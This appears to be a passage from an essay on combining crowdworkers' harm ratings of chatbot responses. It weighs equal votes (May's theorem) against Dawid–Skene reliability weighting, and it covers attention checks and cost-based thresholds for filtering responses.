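Supporters of equal votes can appeal to a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual votes or preferences. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, characterised majority rule between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states his four conditions:

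- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if voters exchange their votes with one another.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if some voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and a tie breaks in its favour.

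Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose two votes for "harmful" and two for "safe" produced "harmful". If everyone switched sides, neutrality would require "safe", but the count would still be two each, so the result would have to stay "harmful". An even split must therefore be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one voter moving to "harmful" breaks the tie in that direction, and further moves the same way can't undo it, so the side with more votes always wins.

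Reliability weights break anonymity. Hansen (2009) shows in *Kenneth O. May* that counting one voter twice violates anonymity but none of May's other three conditions. In the invented pool, a rater from the larger group who says "harmful" outweighs two from the smaller group who say "safe". If the heavier rater trades votes with one of the others, the count is still one "harmful" to two "safe", but "safe" now wins. Full Dawid–Skene can also break neutrality, because a cautious rater's "harmful" counts for less than the same rater's "safe".

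A defender of Dawid–Skene could reply that it does treat raters equally across the whole table, because if A and B exchanged their entire records, they would also exchange weights and every label would stay the same. Some raters earn less weight, but under the same rule as everyone else. This reply works if low weights reflect carelessness or ignorance. It is much weaker if they reflect membership of the smaller group, because those raters could earn more weight only by giving up their own standard.

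May's theorem also covers only two options, so it doesn't single out one rule for choosing among several harm categories. Nor does it prove that equal votes are always fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that weighting voters by how much they have at stake maximises total benefit. In the Pell Grant example, the students who needed the grant would get 20 times the weight of those who found the information a slight nuisance, and would win. This supports unequal votes where no answer is correct, but with weights based on stakes rather than reliability.

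### Recruited raters and other ways to catch spam

The argument for equal votes assumes that the raters are the right people to vote. Giving three crowdworkers equal votes leaves everyone else without a say, and a panel that small is an unreliable poll. The democratic argument applies only if the project recruits a representative sample and gives that sample real power over the decision. Weighting the same three people by reliability wouldn't make them more representative either.

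The argument for weighting has a gap too, because a project can catch many inattentive raters without comparing anyone's opinions. Several checks are available:

| Check | Random clicker | Rater who always gives one answer | Careful dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with obvious answers | Usually fails | Fails if the correct answers vary | Passes |
| The same item again later | Often contradicts earlier answers | Passes | Usually passes |
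| Time spent | Fails if too fast to have read the item | Fails if too fast to have read the item | Usually passes |
| The same two responses in reverse order | Often contradicts earlier choices | Contradicts every earlier choice | Usually passes |

No single check is enough. Repeating harm items will miss a person who always clicks "safe", and a spammer who waits before clicking can get past a minimum response time. Fleisig and colleagues note that honest raters sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons, so the pass mark matters. Suppose a check has ten two-choice questions, where the correct answer is "harmful" for half and "safe" for the other half, and attentive raters get each question right 95% of the time. With a pass mark of nine, only 1% of random clickers pass, but 9% of attentive raters fail. With a pass mark of eight, 5% of random clickers pass and only 1% of attentive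 raters fail.

The test questions must have answers that people with different values would agree on. If the organisers use borderline items and mark their own answers as correct, the check measures agreement with the organisers. That is appropriate when raters are applying the organisers' judgment to more items, but it defeats the purpose of a survey.

Consistency checks also can't show that raters are answering the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Finding such differences requires interviewing raters or comparing how groups respond to particular items.

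A project can limit the extra labeling these checks require by repeating only a small sample of items. The checks also reduce the need for agreement-based filters, which often removed dissenters in the tests described earlier. Once the spam is gone, weighting is still useful for accounting for differences in raters' skill, provided that the question has a right answer.

### From a label to a decision

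Even a correct label doesn't settle what to do. Suppose that allowing a harmful response is four times as costly as blocking a safe one. If the probability of harm is q, allowing the response has an expected cost of 4q and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Blocking is better when:

4q > 1 − q, or q > 0.2

If a missed harm is c times as bad as a false alarm, a filter should block a response when its probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + c). A response with a 30% chance of being harmful should get the label "safe" if the aim is to guess the correct label, but a filter should block it if 1/(1 + c) is below 30%. Another system might use the same 30% to send the response to a human reviewer. A project that stores only the winning label loses the probability it needs for either decision.

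A cut-off of 0.2 violates neutrality because it treats the two options unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a bias can be justifiable, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Here the bias is in the opposite direction, towards caution.

The calculation needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in five responses given a 20% chance of harm should turn out to be harmful. Dawid–Skene's probabilities are often poorly calibrated. When nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, as they were for the anaesthetists' patients, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 will change hardly any decisions. Experts could check a sample of items near the cut-off, if the question is one they can settle.

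It is also easy to put the wrong number into the formula, because a reliability model's probability of harm differs from the share of raters who see harm. Suppose three of ten raters call a response harmful, each rater is right 80% of the time, and harmful and safe responses are equally common. The share is 30%, but under Dawid–Skene's assumptions the probability of harm is about 0.4%, because "safe" has four more votes than "harmful".

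If the question is whether a dose is toxic, 0.4% is the relevant number, and the response should be allowed. But if all ten raters understood the response and three object to it on principle, 0.4% is only the model's confidence that "harmful" is the consensus label, not the chance that a user will be harmed by their own standards.

A project could still use a cut-off of 0.2 for a question of values, but it would apply to the share of people who find the response harmful. Suppose that each of these people loses 4 units if the chatbot gives the response, and everyone else loses 1 unit if the chatbot withholds it. Blocking the response then causes less total loss when more than 20% of people find it harmful. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the 4-to-1 ratio is now a comparison between different people's losses, and someone has to defend that comparison.

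The share also has to be calculated from enough raters. With random panels of five, this cut-off would let through more than half of the responses that 30% of the population objects to.
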